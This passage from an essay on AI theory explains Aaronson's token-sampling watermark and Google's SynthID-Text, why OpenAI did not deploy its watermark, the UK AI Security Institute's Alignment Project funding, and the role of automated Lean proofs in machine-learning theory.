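Commercial interest can stop a result even after a laboratory has built it. In 2022 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, where he designed a watermark for text. Normally, software picks each next token i at random with the probability p_i that the model gives it. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r_i between 0 and 1 for each possible token. The software picks the token with the highest value of

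r_i^(1/p_i)

The numbers look random to anyone without the key, and each token still comes up with probability p_i, so the watermark shouldn't make the text any worse.

Someone with the key can recompute r for each token in a text and add up −log(1 − r). Ordinary text averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favored tokens with a high r. If every token was a choice between two equally likely options, the average is 1.5, so 100 tokens total about 150 instead of 100, while chance variation in ordinary text is about 10. The method works poorly on short answers, which have too few tokens for the difference to stand out from chance, and on predictable ones, because the software can't influence the choice when only one next token is likely.

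Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype text watermarking tool at OpenAI. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective given enough text. OpenAI had surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly a third said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The company said publicly that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried about stigmatizing people who use AI to write in a second language.

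Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described Google's SynthID-Text watermark in *Nature* in October 2024. It draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, using secret random scores to decide each match. One version preserves the model's probabilities on average. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. It then released the code.

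Rewording weakens both watermarks, and both can leave the quality of the text unchanged, so the mathematics doesn't explain why only Google deployed one. OpenAI's survey suggests that competition explains it better. A company risks losing users if it adds a watermark and its competitors don't, even if a theorem shows that the watermark leaves text quality unchanged.

### Public funding for alignment theory

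Governments can pay for theory that no company has a commercial reason to develop. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, when the institute announced grants to 60 projects, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

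The project's stated aim is for advanced AI systems to act as people intend, without harmful side effects. It seeks out specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cryptography, many of whom have never worked on AI safety, and also funds experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the funders, which may help grantees' results reach the laboratories, but their funding doesn't commit them to using those results. The first grants are too recent to have changed any published training recipe.

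### Automated proof

AI systems can now prove major theorems and write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Such checking would have caught the mistakes in the convergence proofs for Adam and AMSGrad, but it probably would not have changed which optimizer developers used. Proofs did not delay the most useful results either. The derivation of DPO takes less than a page, and the identity behind the COMPAS dispute takes a few lines of algebra.

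Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in a real training run. Kosson's team had to measure actual networks to discover that μP's alignment assumption fails early in training. A formally verified derivation would have relied on the same assumption.

Still, proofs may have been scarcer than these examples suggest. Theorists often assume things like infinite width or independent errors because they can't prove anything otherwise. If AI systems can handle messier assumptions, theorists could start from what they measure in real models and work out what follows. Zhang and colleagues' work on Adam suggests how much labor this could save. Part of their 2022 proof took about 44 pages, and the same part took about 18 in the 2026 version. Automated proof should help most where the goal is the guarantee itself, as with verified software.

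Simon and colleagues considered the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026 they predicted that breakthroughs would more likely come from human scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. AI's recent record in mathematics makes that prediction less certain. They also argued that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, and this holds whether people or AI find the theory.

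If proofs take less work, theorists could also produce many more theorems that don't affect how AI systems are trained or evaluated, because stating a convenient assumption is easier than testing it on a frontier model. Testing requires computing power and access to the model's internals and training data, all of which the leading laboratories have and most theorists don't.
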